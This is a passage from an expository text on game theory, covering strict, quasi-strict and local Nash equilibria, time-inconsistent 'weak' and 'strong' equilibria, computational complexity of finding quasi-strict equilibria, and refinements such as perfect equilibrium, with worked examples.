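The two equilibria also react differently when demand changes. If the 12 in the price formula falls to 11.9, firms with spare capacity reduce their output from 4 to about 3.97, while firms with a capacity of 3 still produce 3. Lotidis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. An equilibrium of a continuous game remains an equilibrium under every sufficiently small change in the payoff gradients if and only if there is a number m > 0 such that

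v(x*) · z ≤ −m × (length of z)

for every direction z in which the players can move from x*, including limits of such directions. An interior point can never satisfy this, because z and −z are then both feasible and the product cannot be negative for both. So (4,4) is strict but does not survive these changes, whereas (3,3) does. For finite games the condition is equivalent to strictness.

Including limiting directions matters when the action set has a curved edge. Suppose a single player picks a point in a disc and receives its height as the payoff. The top of the disc, x*, is the only best choice, and v(x*) · (x − x*) is negative for every other point x. But the edge is level at x*, so the limiting direction along it is horizontal and its product with v(x*) is zero. A slight sideways tilt in the payoff moves the best point.

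### Strict concavity

In the Cournot duopoly, the second derivative of a firm's profit with respect to its own quantity is −2 whatever the other firm does. The profit is therefore strictly concave in that quantity, so its value midway between any two different quantities exceeds the average of its values at the two. Strict concavity of each player's payoff in their own action is enough to make every equilibrium strict. No player can have two best responses to the same actions of the others, because the point halfway between them would give a higher payoff than either.

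In a finite game, each player's payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy, so it is not strictly concave unless the player has only one action. For this reason, some existence proofs add a small strictly concave term to the payoff.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, showed that an equilibrium exists even if the actions open to one player depend on what the others choose. He also found a concavity condition under which there is only one equilibrium. For games in which each player has a fixed action set, Mertikopoulos and Zhou state a condition of this kind as

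(v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) < 0 whenever x′ differs from x.

To see why the condition gives uniqueness, suppose that x and x′ are both equilibria. The variational inequality gives v(x) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0 at x and v(x′) · (x − x′) ≤ 0 at x′. Adding the two yields (v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0, which the condition rules out unless x = x′. For profiles that differ in only one player's action, the condition amounts to strict concavity of that player's payoff in that action, so the unique equilibrium is strict.

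In the Cournot duopoly, if the two quantities change by d₁ and d₂, the left-hand side of the condition is

−d₁² − d₂² − (d₁ + d₂)²,

which is negative unless both changes are zero. So (4,4) is the only equilibrium.

The uniqueness condition is much more demanding than strictness. Mertikopoulos and Zhou consider Cournot markets in which each firm's output affects the price at its own rate bᵢ. They drew these rates at random between 0 and 1 for markets of 2 to 100 firms, and a second-derivative test for the condition succeeded in 65 to 75 per cent of cases. But the second derivative of firm i's profit with respect to its own output is −2bᵢ < 0 in every market, so all equilibria are strict even where the test fails.

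Strictly concave games can also have many equilibria. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, describe two people, Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms. Betty chooses any real number x and Sue any real number y, and they want to minimise the costs

- Betty: x²/2 − xy,
- Sue: y²/2 − xy.

Given Sue's choice y, Betty's cost exceeds its lowest possible value by (x − y)²/2, so her only best response is to match y. The same holds for Sue. Every point with x = y is therefore a strict equilibrium, and these points form a line. This could not happen in a finite game, where a strict equilibrium has no other equilibrium close to it.

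These strict equilibria also do not survive small changes in the costs. If the term xy in Betty's cost becomes 1.001xy, her best response is x = 1.001y while Sue's is still y = x. The only equilibrium left is (0,0), so the strict equilibrium at (5,5) disappears and there is no other equilibrium near it.

### Local equilibria without concavity

When payoffs are not concave, the variational inequality can hold at a point that is not an equilibrium of any kind. For example, if a player chooses x between −1 and 1 and receives x², the inequality holds at x = 0 because the derivative is zero, but x = 0 is the worst choice. Without concavity, derivatives at a single point can at best establish a *local* equilibrium, where no player can gain from a small enough unilateral deviation. A local equilibrium is strict if every such deviation causes a loss. The condition with m > 0 from Lotidis and colleagues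 guarantees this even without concavity, since the first-order loss outweighs all higher-order terms close to x*.

At interior points, where the first-order term is zero, the second derivatives become important. Ratliff and colleagues work with costs, so each player wants a minimum. For each player, take the gradient of that player's cost in the player's own action, and the matrix of second derivatives in the same action, known as the Hessian. Their results are these:

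1. At every local equilibrium, all the own-gradients are zero and all the own-Hessians are positive semidefinite, which means that no direction curves downward.
2. If all the own-gradients are zero and all the own-Hessians are positive definite, so that every direction curves upward, the point is a strict local equilibrium.

A differential Nash equilibrium is a point that meets the second set of conditions. The proof applies the second-order test for a minimum to each player in turn. If player i moves by a small step h and the others stay put, i's cost changes by about ½ h · Hᵢh, where Hᵢ is the own-Hessian, and this term is positive for every nonzero h.

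There is a gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions. Consider a single player who chooses a number x, with three possible costs:

| Cost | First derivative at 0 | Second derivative at 0 | Status of x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 0 | 0 | strict equilibrium |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | weak equilibrium |
| x³ | 0 | 0 | not an equilibrium |

All three satisfy the necessary conditions but not the sufficient ones. The cost x⁴ therefore shows that an equilibrium can be strict without being a differential Nash equilibrium, and x³ shows that a semidefinite Hessian does not guarantee an equilibrium.

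Even a positive definite Hessian does not rule out distant deviations that cost the same or less. Suppose a player's cost is x²(3 − x). At x = 0 the first derivative is 0 and the second is 6, so x = 0 is a strict local equilibrium. These derivatives don't depend on which values of x are allowed, but whether x = 0 is a Nash equilibrium does. If x must lie between −1 and 2, every other choice costs more than 0, so the equilibrium is strict. If the upper limit is 3, then x = 3 also costs 0 and the equilibrium is weak. If the upper limit is 4, then x = 4 costs −16 and x = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium.

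Ratliff and colleagues accept this limit because checking every deviation is generally intractable when costs are not convex, whereas their test uses only the costs and derivatives at one point. Their test also does not establish that an equilibrium is isolated, since every point on Betty and Sue's line passes it. To guarantee that no other equilibrium lies nearby, they add the condition that the matrix of derivatives of every player's own-gradient with respect to every player's actions is invertible. Betty and Sue's game fails this condition because its matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and so has determinant zero.

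### Almost all smooth zero-sum games

Borderline cases such as x⁴ are exceptional in two-player zero-sum games where one player minimises a smooth function f and the other maximises it. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020) prove in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All'* that for almost every f, all local equilibria are differential Nash equilibria, and hence strict, and are also isolated. "Almost every" means that these functions form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change can bring any f into the set, and sufficiently small changes to a function in the set keep it there. The theorem does not guarantee that a local equilibrium exists.

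In a zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium is isolated, so a line of equilibria like Betty and Sue's cannot arise. The effect of player 2's action on player 1's gradient and the effect of player 1's action on player 2's gradient have opposite signs. When the matrix of derivatives of both players' gradients is multiplied on both sides by a step h, these effects cancel, leaving the sum of the players' own second-order terms. That sum is positive for every nonzero h, so the matrix is invertible and the equilibrium is isolated.

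How does this fit with matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is weak? If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected payoff is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The matching pennies payoff is linear in each player's own probability, so both own second derivatives are zero and the game belongs to the exceptional set. So does every finite zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium in which both players randomise. Adding a small amount of curvature takes matching pennies out of the set. If each player transfers to the other ε times the squared distance between their own probability and 1/2, the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2) becomes strict. If the transfer goes the other way, each player gains by moving away from 1/2, and the equilibrium disappears. Almost all smooth zero-sum games thus have only strict local equilibria, but this result does not extend to finite games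 with mixed strategies, because their payoffs are always linear in each player's own mixed strategy.

### "Weak" and "strong" equilibria against one's later selves

First-order conditions have led to a different use of the word "weak" in the study of decisions over time. A plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow, for instance because a person discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. One approach, dating to Robert Strotz in the 1950s, treats the person at different times as different players. An equilibrium is then a plan that no self wants to change, given that all later selves will follow it.

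If time passes in separate steps, one can compare the payoff from the planned action with the payoff from any other action at that step. In continuous time a change of action at a single instant normally has no effect. The standard definition therefore lets the present self deviate for a short period of length ε before the original plan resumes. Let G(ε) be the gain from this deviation. The plan is a weak equilibrium if, for every alternative and in every situation, the limit of

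G(ε)/ε

is at most zero as ε shrinks to zero (or the upper limit, if there is no ordinary one).

He and Zhou (2021) illustrate the weakness of the definition with a simple case in their survey of this literature, *Who Are I*. If G(ε) = ε², then G(ε)/ε = ε, which tends to zero, so the plan passes the test even though the deviation is profitable for every positive ε. Such a plan is a stationary point but not an optimum, like zero for the function x³.

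Huang and Zhou (2019), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, therefore define a strong equilibrium by comparing the payoffs directly. For every alternative and every situation, deviating for a short enough time must bring no gain. Every strong equilibrium is also weak. A weak equilibrium is strong if the limit of G(ε)/ε is negative for every alternative that differs from it, because G(ε) is then negative for all small ε.

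Huang and Zhou study a system that moves at random among finitely many states, at rates the decision-maker controls. Under some smoothness conditions, they show that a plan is strong if its rates in each state are the only ones optimal to first order. Their proof also needs the second-order terms, because an alternative may agree with the plan in the present state and differ only in a state the system might reach before the deviation ends.

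Huang and Zhou's example is a machine that is either working or broken. The owner chooses how hard to repair it when it is broken (a) and how hard to run it when it is working (b). While it works, it yields 2 − (1 − b)², which is strictly concave in b. The only weak equilibrium is a = 5/12 and b = 7/12, and it is also strong. Huang and Zhou then replace the yield curve below b = 7/12 with its tangent at that point. The same plan is still a weak equilibrium, but every b between 0 and 7/12 is equally good to first order, and lower values do better to second order. The owner therefore gains by running the machine less hard for a short while, so the equilibrium is no longer strong. The altered problem has a strong equilibrium at a ≈ 0.424 and b = 0 instead.

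Huang and Zhou also use concavity to prove existence. When the available rates form closed, bounded and convex sets, a weak equilibrium exists if the immediate payoff is concave in the rates, and a strong one exists if the payoff is strictly concave and the smoothness conditions hold. They show that as the time steps shrink, equilibria of discrete-time versions converge to a weak equilibrium, which need not be strong.

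Strong equilibria do not always exist. He and Zhou report that three well-known portfolio and consumption problems have none. This led Xue Dong He and Zhaoli Jiang to propose an intermediate notion, the "regular" equilibrium, which exists in all three. In *Variance strikes back*, Possamaï and Rossato (2025) still describe the weak definition as the most widely adopted, but note that a weak equilibrium may be only a stationary point.

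The terms "weak" and "strong" have different meanings for equilibria in continuous time than for Nash equilibria. At a weak equilibrium in continuous time, the present self may be able to gain by deviating, whereas no player can do so at a weak Nash equilibrium. A strong equilibrium in continuous time rules out gains but allows ties, so its closest counterpart is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, not a strict one. It is also unrelated to Aumann's strong equilibrium, which concerns coalitions.

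## Quasi-strict equilibrium: every best response is used

Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is pure, so strictness rejects all mixed equilibria alike. Harsanyi's quasi-strict condition, from 1973, accepts some of them. An equilibrium s is quasi-strict if, for every player i,

support of sᵢ = set of i's pure best responses to s₋ᵢ.

At any Nash equilibrium, the support of each player's strategy is a subset of that player's pure best responses. At a quasi-strict equilibrium the two sets are equal, so each player plays every pure best response with positive probability.

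The mixed equilibria of matching pennies and the coordination game are quasi-strict because both players use both of their actions. The equilibrium (B,R) of game W is not quasi-strict, because player 1 never plays T, which does as well as B against R. The strict equilibria of a finite game are exactly its pure quasi-strict equilibria. A strict equilibrium is quasi-strict because each player's only best response is the action they play. Conversely, each player in a pure quasi-strict equilibrium has just one pure best response, so the equilibrium is strict.

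Quasi-strictness is the strict complementarity of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Of an action's probability sᵢ(a) and the loss μᵢ(a) from switching to it, exactly one is zero, which at a Nash equilibrium means that

sᵢ(a) + μᵢ(a) > 0 for every player i and every action a.

A player at a quasi-strict equilibrium may be indifferent between the actions in the support, but would lose by switching to any other action. If the other players' strategies change slightly, that loss remains positive, so all of the player's best responses are still in the support. At (B,R) in game W, by contrast, if player 2 plays L with any positive probability, player 1's only best response is T, which is outside the support.

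### A game with quasi-strict equilibria but no strict one

Hansen and Nie illustrate the condition with this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | −1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 gets 1 for matching T with L, M with C or B with R, and so wants to match the most likely row. At (T,L) player 1 would rather play M, and at (M,C) player 1 would rather play T. That leaves (B,R) as the only pure equilibrium, and it is weak because T also gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against R, so the game has no strict equilibrium.

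Now suppose player 2 plays L and C with probability 1/2 each. Every row then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2. If player 1 plays T, M and B with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), player 2's expected payoff is 0.4 from L or C and 0.2 from R. Player 1 uses all three best responses and player 2 uses both of theirs, so this is a quasi-strict equilibrium. If player 1 instead plays (1/2, 1/2, 0), the profile is still an equilibrium but is no longer quasi-strict, because B is a best response that player 1 never uses.

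These two profiles belong to a line of equilibria in which player 2 keeps to the same mixture and player 1 plays

((1 − r)/2, (1 − r)/2, r), with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/3.

The equilibria with r strictly between 0 and 1/3 are quasi-strict. At r = 1/3 all three rows are equally likely, so R becomes a best response that player 2 does not use. The game's other equilibria form a second line, on which player 2 plays R and player 1 plays T with probability t ≤ 1/2 and B otherwise. Again, only the endpoints, t = 0 and t = 1/2, are not quasi-strict.

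As r falls from 0.2 towards 0, every profile is quasi-strict, but the limit at r = 0 is not. The set of quasi-strict equilibria is therefore not closed. This means it cannot be the set of fixed points of any map to which Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem applies, so an existence proof has to be less direct.

### Almost all games

Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games every Nash equilibrium is quasi-strict. Counting equations suggests why. Once we know which actions the players use, their indifference between those actions gives as many equations as there are free probabilities. An unused action that gives the same payoff as the used ones adds an equation but no unknown. The probabilities that solve the original equations satisfy this extra one only for exceptional payoffs.

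The payoffs in the game above are of this special kind, and a small change to them removes the ties. Suppose player 1 gets 0.01 more from B, whatever player 2 does. Then B is the only best response to R, so (B,R) is strict, and the game has no other equilibrium. If player 1 gets 0.01 less from B instead, there are three equilibria, all of them quasi-strict:

| Player 1's probabilities of T, M, B | Player 2's probabilities of L, C, R |
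|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.495, 0.485, 0.02 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 |

So a game with infinitely many equilibria can have some nearby games with one equilibrium and others with three. This cannot happen in a two-player game whose equilibria are all quasi-strict. Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, cites a 1981 result by Jansen that such a game has finitely many equilibria and that every game close enough to it has the same number.

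### Zero-sum games

Special games still matter because many games of interest have ties built into their rules. For two-player zero-sum games, the existence of a quasi-strict equilibrium was settled long before Harsanyi stated the condition in general form. Fujimoto, Karunathilake and Ranade (2018), in *Bimatrix Games Have a Quasi-Strict Equilibrium*, trace it to work by Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley on the "essential" strategies of such games. Their results follow from theorems about linear inequalities and do not need a fixed-point theorem.

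Brandt and Fischer, in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, add that all quasi-strict equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same support. Let (s₁, s₂) be a quasi-strict equilibrium, and let v be player 1's equilibrium payoff, which is the same at every equilibrium of such a game. Suppose player 1 uses action a at some equilibrium (t₁, t₂). In a zero-sum game players can combine strategies from different equilibria, so (t₁, s₂) is also an equilibrium and a pays v against s₂. This makes a a best response to s₂, so s₁ must use it. The same argument applies to player 2, so a quasi-strict equilibrium uses every action that appears in any equilibrium. The game from Hansen and Nie, which is not zero-sum, has quasi-strict equilibria with two different supports.

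One can find a quasi-strict equilibrium of a zero-sum game by linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Brandt and Fischer's program looks for equilibrium strategies and a number ε such that every action's probability plus its payoff shortfall is at least ε, and makes ε as large as possible. Since a quasi-strict equilibrium exists, the largest ε is positive, and strict complementarity holds at the solution. Take the game in which player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts:

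| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 plays L at every equilibrium, and player 1 may play T with any probability p. The sums are p for T, 1 − p for B and 1 for L. The sum for R is also p, because player 2 would lose p by switching to R. The smallest sum is largest at p = 1/2, so the program selects an even mixture of T and B.

### Dominated strategies

That solution is an odd recommendation for player 1, who plays B half the time even though T weakly dominates it. T never does worse than B and does better if player 2 plays R. Every quasi-strict equilibrium of this game gives B positive probability, so the problem is not specific to the program.

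The same thing happens in Basu and Weibull's two-by-two game, where player 1 gets 1 from either T or B against L. Every quasi-strict equilibrium therefore mixes T with the weakly dominated B, while player 2 plays L. The only equilibrium without B is (T,L), which is not quasi-strict. As Hansen and Nie note, van Damme had already shown that a two-player game may have no quasi-strict equilibrium that avoids dominated strategies.

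The examples count against treating quasi-strictness as a standard of good play. An unused best response can be a sign that an equilibrium is fragile, as T is at (B,R) in game W, or it can be an action a careful player has good reason to avoid. The definition does not distinguish between the two cases.

One argument for quasi-strict equilibrium builds on axioms that Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proposed for which strategies rational players could justify to one another. David Squires showed how to use any quasi-strict equilibrium to construct sets of strategies that satisfy these axioms. Brandt and Fischer say this result can be read to mean that it is legitimate to assume common knowledge of rationality in any game that has a quasi-strict equilibrium. This reading requires the equilibrium to exist but does not require anyone to play it.

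### Every two-player game has one

For two-player games that are not zero-sum, the question stayed open until the 1990s. Norde (1999), in *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria*, proved that every finite two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium ("bimatrix" refers to the two payoff matrices, one for each player). The proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a sequence of maps that approximate the players' best responses increasingly closely, then uses the limits of the fixed points to obtain a quasi-strict equilibrium. The last step is delicate because a limit of quasi-strict equilibria need not be quasi-strict, as the example above shows.

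Norde's proof used seven lemmas, and Fujimoto and colleagues wanted one that a teacher could present in a lecture or two. They replaced Brouwer's theorem with Kakutani's and changed the best-response map to remove the equilibria that are not quasi-strict. A year later, in *Corrigenda* (2019), they reported at least two errors in their proof and called it "too sloppy in dealing with a really subtle problem".

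Hansen and Nie's proof of 2026 is much simpler than Norde's and needs no limit. It has five steps.

1. Divide player 1's set of mixed strategies into regions according to player 2's best response. In the three-by-three game the set is a triangle, with one region where T is the most likely row, one where M is and one where B is. Where regions meet, player 2 has several best responses. Divide player 2's set in the same way according to player 1's best response. The faces of this division are the regions themselves, their edges and their corners (and, with more actions, the sides of every dimension in between).

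2. Choose one point inside each face; for a corner, this is the corner itself. Then join the chosen points of nested faces, such as a corner, an edge that ends there and a region bordered by that edge. The joins cut each strategy set into small simplices.

3. For a chosen point p in player 1's set, let S₁(p) be player 1's strategy of playing every action in the support of p with equal probability. Let R₂(p) be player 2's strategy of playing every best response to p with equal probability. Define S₂ and R₁ in the same way for the chosen points in player 2's set. Between chosen points, fill in the values linearly. All four maps are then continuous.

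4. Build a map like the one Nash used in 1951, which raises the probability of actions with a positive gain. For player 1, replace the gain from an action by the amount by which its probability in R₁(y) exceeds its probability in S₁(x), and do the same for player 2 with R₂(x) and S₂(y). Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point (x, y). By Nash's argument all the excesses are zero there, so S₁(x) = R₁(y) and S₂(y) = R₂(x).

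5. The point x is a weighted average of the chosen points of some nested faces in player 1's set, with positive weights, and y is a similar average in player 2's set. Let p be the chosen point of the *largest* face in the chain for x, and q the chosen point of the *smallest* face in the chain for y. Then (p, q) is a quasi-strict equilibrium.

The last step works because, as we move along a chain from a face to a larger one that contains it, the support of the chosen point can only grow, while the set of best responses to it can only shrink. For example, all three columns are best responses for player 2 at the centre of player 1's triangle, but only one is a best response inside a region.

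Since S₁(x) = R₁(y), both sides give positive probability to the same actions. S₁(x) averages equal mixtures over nested supports, so it uses exactly the actions in the largest support, which is the support of p. R₁(y) averages equal mixtures over nested sets of best responses, so it uses exactly the actions in the largest of these sets. That set corresponds to the smallest face, so it consists of player 1's pure best responses to q. Hence the support of p equals this set of best responses.

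For player 2, the argument uses the actions with the *highest* probability in S₂(y) = R₂(x). An average of equal mixtures over nested sets gives the highest probability to the actions in the smallest set, because they belong to all the sets. In S₂(y), the smallest set is the support of q. In R₂(x), it is the set of best responses to p, because p comes from the largest face. These two sets are therefore also equal, so (p, q) is quasi-strict.

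In the three-by-three game, let the chosen point of each edge be its midpoint. One edge in player 1's triangle runs from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its midpoint is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6). In player 2's triangle, the three regions meet at the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0). These two points form a quasi-strict equilibrium on the first line, with r = 1/6. The construction can produce only one other equilibrium, which is on the second line, where player 1 plays T with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, and player 2 plays R.

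The construction avoids the obstacle of the open set because it has to find only one of finitely many chosen points, all well away from the ends of the lines, rather than the whole set of quasi-strict equilibria. The fixed point (x, y) itself need not be an equilibrium. Hansen and Nie developed their proofs with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra, which corrected the step that extracts the equilibrium from the fixed point.

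### Three players

With three or more players, a quasi-strict equilibrium may not exist. Van Damme gave an early example, and Viossat gives another, supplied by Eilon Solan, with only one Nash equilibrium. In this game, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 Left or Right, and player 3 West or East. Payoffs are listed in the order of the players.

| | Left, West | Right, West | Left, East | Right, East |
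|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Top, Left and West are the first actions, and the others are the second actions. Player 2 gets 1 for differing from player 1, player 3 for differing from player 2, and player 1 for differing from player 3. A player who does not differ in this way gets 0, except at (Top, Left, West), where everyone gets 1.

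(Top, Left, West) is an equilibrium, since each player gets 1 and nobody can get more. It is not quasi-strict, because a player who switches alone also gets 1. To see that there is no other equilibrium, let x, y and z be the probabilities of Bottom, Right and East. Player 1 gets 1 − y(1 − z) from Top and 1 − z from Bottom, so Bottom is a best response only if z ≤ y(1 − z), and Top only if z ≥ y(1 − z). The conditions for player 2 compare x with z(1 − x), and those for player 3 compare y with x(1 − y).

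- Suppose that x, y and z are all positive. Then all the second actions are best responses, so z ≤ y(1 − z) < y, y ≤ x(1 − y) < x and x ≤ z(1 − x) < z. Together these give z < y < x < z, which is impossible.
- Suppose that x = 0. If z were positive, East would be a best response, so y ≤ x(1 − y) = 0 and player 2 would play Left for certain. But Left is a best response only if x ≥ z(1 − x), which here means 0 ≥ z. So z must be 0. Top is then a best response only if y is 0 as well. The same reasoning applies if we start from y = 0 or z = 0, because the players' positions are interchangeable in a cycle.

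Viossat uses this game to show that, with three players, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn a unique equilibrium into infinitely many. If player 3's payoff at (Top, Left, East) falls from 1 to 1 − ε, player 1 can play Bottom with any probability up to ε/(1 + ε) while the others still play Left and West, and all these profiles are equilibria. Viossat also shows that if a game's only equilibrium is quasi-strict, every equilibrium of every game close enough to it has the same support and is also quasi-strict. Viossat left open whether, with three or more players, such a nearby game can have more than one equilibrium.

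Brandt and Fischer give a more everyday example. Alice, Bob and Charlie simultaneously decide whether to raise a hand, and the loser takes out the garbage. Alice loses if exactly one hand goes up, Bob if exactly two do, and Charlie if none or all three do. The loser gets 0 and the others get 1. In the only equilibrium, Alice raises her hand, Bob does not, and Charlie raises his with probability 1/2. Charlie never loses. Alice and Bob each lose half the time, and neither can change their own odds by switching alone, so each has a best response that they do not use. Each could also guarantee an average payoff of 1/2 with a different strategy, whatever the others do.

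Brandt and Fischer prove that every symmetric game with two actions per player has a quasi-strict equilibrium, however many players there are, though identical players may have to use different strategies in it. For example, suppose two players each get 1 for playing A against B and 0 otherwise. The only symmetric equilibrium is (A,A), where B is an unused best response for both. In the quasi-strict equilibria, one player plays A and the other mixes A and B. Brandt and Fischer left open whether symmetric games with more actions always have a quasi-strict equilibrium.

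### A unique correlated equilibrium is quasi-strict

Viossat found a condition that guarantees quasi-strictness for any number of players. It uses Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions need not be independent. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what they can infer from their own instruction about the others' instructions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the actions are drawn independently.

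Viossat proves that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium. It must be a Nash equilibrium because the game has at least one, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The proof of quasi-strictness starts from a theorem of Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle about switching rules. A switching rule specifies what a player plays instead of each action, possibly at random. Every finite game has a set of these rules, one for each player, such that for any combination of actions, the players' gains from each applying their own rule while the others stay put add up to at least zero. The total is positive for every combination that has probability zero in all correlated equilibria.

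Let σ be the unique correlated equilibrium. Viossat shows that the rules leave each player's strategy in σ unchanged overall. Suppose player i plays an action a outside the support of σᵢ while the others play σ. Every combination that can arise has probability zero in σ, so the total gain from the rules is positive. The other players gain nothing because the rules leave their strategies unchanged, so player i must gain by switching away from a. Hence a is not a best response. Since this holds for every unused action, σ is quasi-strict.

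Viossat's three-player game must therefore have more than one correlated equilibrium. In another, the mediator picks, with equal probability, one of the six combinations that contain both first and second actions. A player told to play the first action gets 1 with probability 2/3 by obeying and 1/3 by disobeying. A player told to play the second action gets 1 with probability 2/3 whether or not they obey.

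The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The coordination game has three Nash equilibria, so it has several correlated equilibria, yet all three Nash equilibria are quasi-strict.

### How hard quasi-strict equilibria are to find

Norde's theorem guarantees that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium but does not provide a fast way to compute one. Computer scientists classify such problems by comparing their difficulty. The class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced, consists of the search problems that one can translate efficiently into a problem about a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The problem is to find another end of a path when given one end. Another end always exists, but the graph may be too large to write down in full, and following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete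 if it belongs to PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

Finding *any* Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Finding a quasi-strict one is at least as hard, since every quasi-strict equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Hansen and Nie settled the open question of whether it is harder by proving that this problem is also in PPAD. They adapted their existence proof by replacing the last step of the map, which rescales probabilities to add up to 1, with a projection onto the nearest point of the strategy set. This makes the map linear on each of finitely many pieces. They also chose the points inside the faces by linear programming, because a face may have too many corners to average. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis had proved that finding a fixed point of such a piecewise-linear map is in PPAD, and the quasi-strict equilibrium can be computed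 quickly from the fixed point.

A game with three or more players may have no quasi-strict equilibrium. Brandt and Fischer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. They also stated that the problem is in NP, because one can guess a strategy profile and check it. But equilibrium probabilities in three-player games can be irrational, so the guess may have no short exact description.

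Hansen and Nie instead prove that deciding whether a quasi-strict equilibrium exists is ∃R-complete for any fixed number of players from three upwards, even in zero-sum games. ∃R is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. It contains NP, and every problem in it can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the input. If Brandt and Fischer's claim about NP were correct, NP and ∃R would be equal, which nobody has proved.

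The reduction behind this result relies on the requirement that players use every best response. It starts from a three-player game in which player 1 can always secure at least 0. Deciding whether players 2 and 3, mixing independently, can hold player 1 to exactly 0 is known to be ∃R-hard. Hansen and Nie give each player one extra action and choose the payoffs so that player 2 never uses the extra action at equilibrium. All of player 3's actions then give a payoff of 0, so player 3 must use all of them at a quasi-strict equilibrium. Player 1's extra action also gives 0, and the zero-sum payoffs ensure that player 1 uses it. Since player 1 uses only best responses, none of player 1's original actions can give more than 0, so players 2 and 3 hold player 1 to 0. Conversely, if they can do so, the enlarged game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. By Nash's theorem, it has a Nash equilibrium in either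 case.

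## Strictness compared with other refinements

Most refinements of Nash equilibrium are weaker than strictness, in that every strict equilibrium satisfies them and so do some weak ones. Many refinements are based on what happens to an equilibrium if players occasionally make mistakes or if the payoffs differ slightly from those in the table.

### Perfect equilibrium

Reinhard Selten's work on refinements grew out of a problem with threats. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to fight an entry. With the payoffs that van Damme uses to explain the problem, the game is this:

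| | Fight | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

(Stay out, Fight) is a Nash equilibrium, although the incumbent would do better to give way if the newcomer entered. It is weak because, when the newcomer stays out, the incumbent gets the same payoff from planning to give way as from planning to fight. A player can drop any threat that is never carried out without changing their own payoff, so a strict equilibrium cannot depend on such a threat. The other pure equilibrium, (Enter, Give way), is strict.

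Selten's remedy, published in 1975, was to suppose that players sometimes choose an action by mistake, as if their hands trembled. Call a profile completely mixed if every player gives every action positive probability. An equilibrium s is perfect, or "trembling-hand perfect", if there is a sequence of completely mixed profiles sᵏ converging to s such that, for every player i and every k,

sᵢ is a best response to sᵏ₋ᵢ.

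If there is any chance that the newcomer enters by mistake, the incumbent's only best response is to give way, so (Stay out, Fight) is not perfect. In game W, (B,R) is not perfect either, because T is player 1's only best response if there is any chance that player 2 plays L.

A strict equilibrium s* is perfect because each player's equilibrium action remains the only best response at every profile close enough to s*. Any sequence of completely mixed profiles that converges to s* therefore meets the definition of perfection once we drop finitely many initial terms.

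Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. If each player must give every action at least a small positive probability, the restricted game has an equilibrium by Kakutani's theorem. As these minimum probabilities shrink to zero, some sequence of the restricted games' equilibria converges to a perfect equilibrium of the original game. The mixed equilibria of matching pennies and the coordination game are perfect because they are completely mixed.

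No perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, and in two-player games every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. Selten defined the concept for game trees, where a player may tremble separately at each decision. The resulting equilibria can differ from those found by applying trembles to the payoff table, and van Damme cites a game by Jean-François Mertens in which the two versions have no equilibrium in common.

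### Proper equilibrium

Perfection places no limit on which mistakes are likely, so adding a useless action to a game can make a bad equilibrium perfect. Here is game W with one more action for each player:

| | L | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Y** | −1, −2 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

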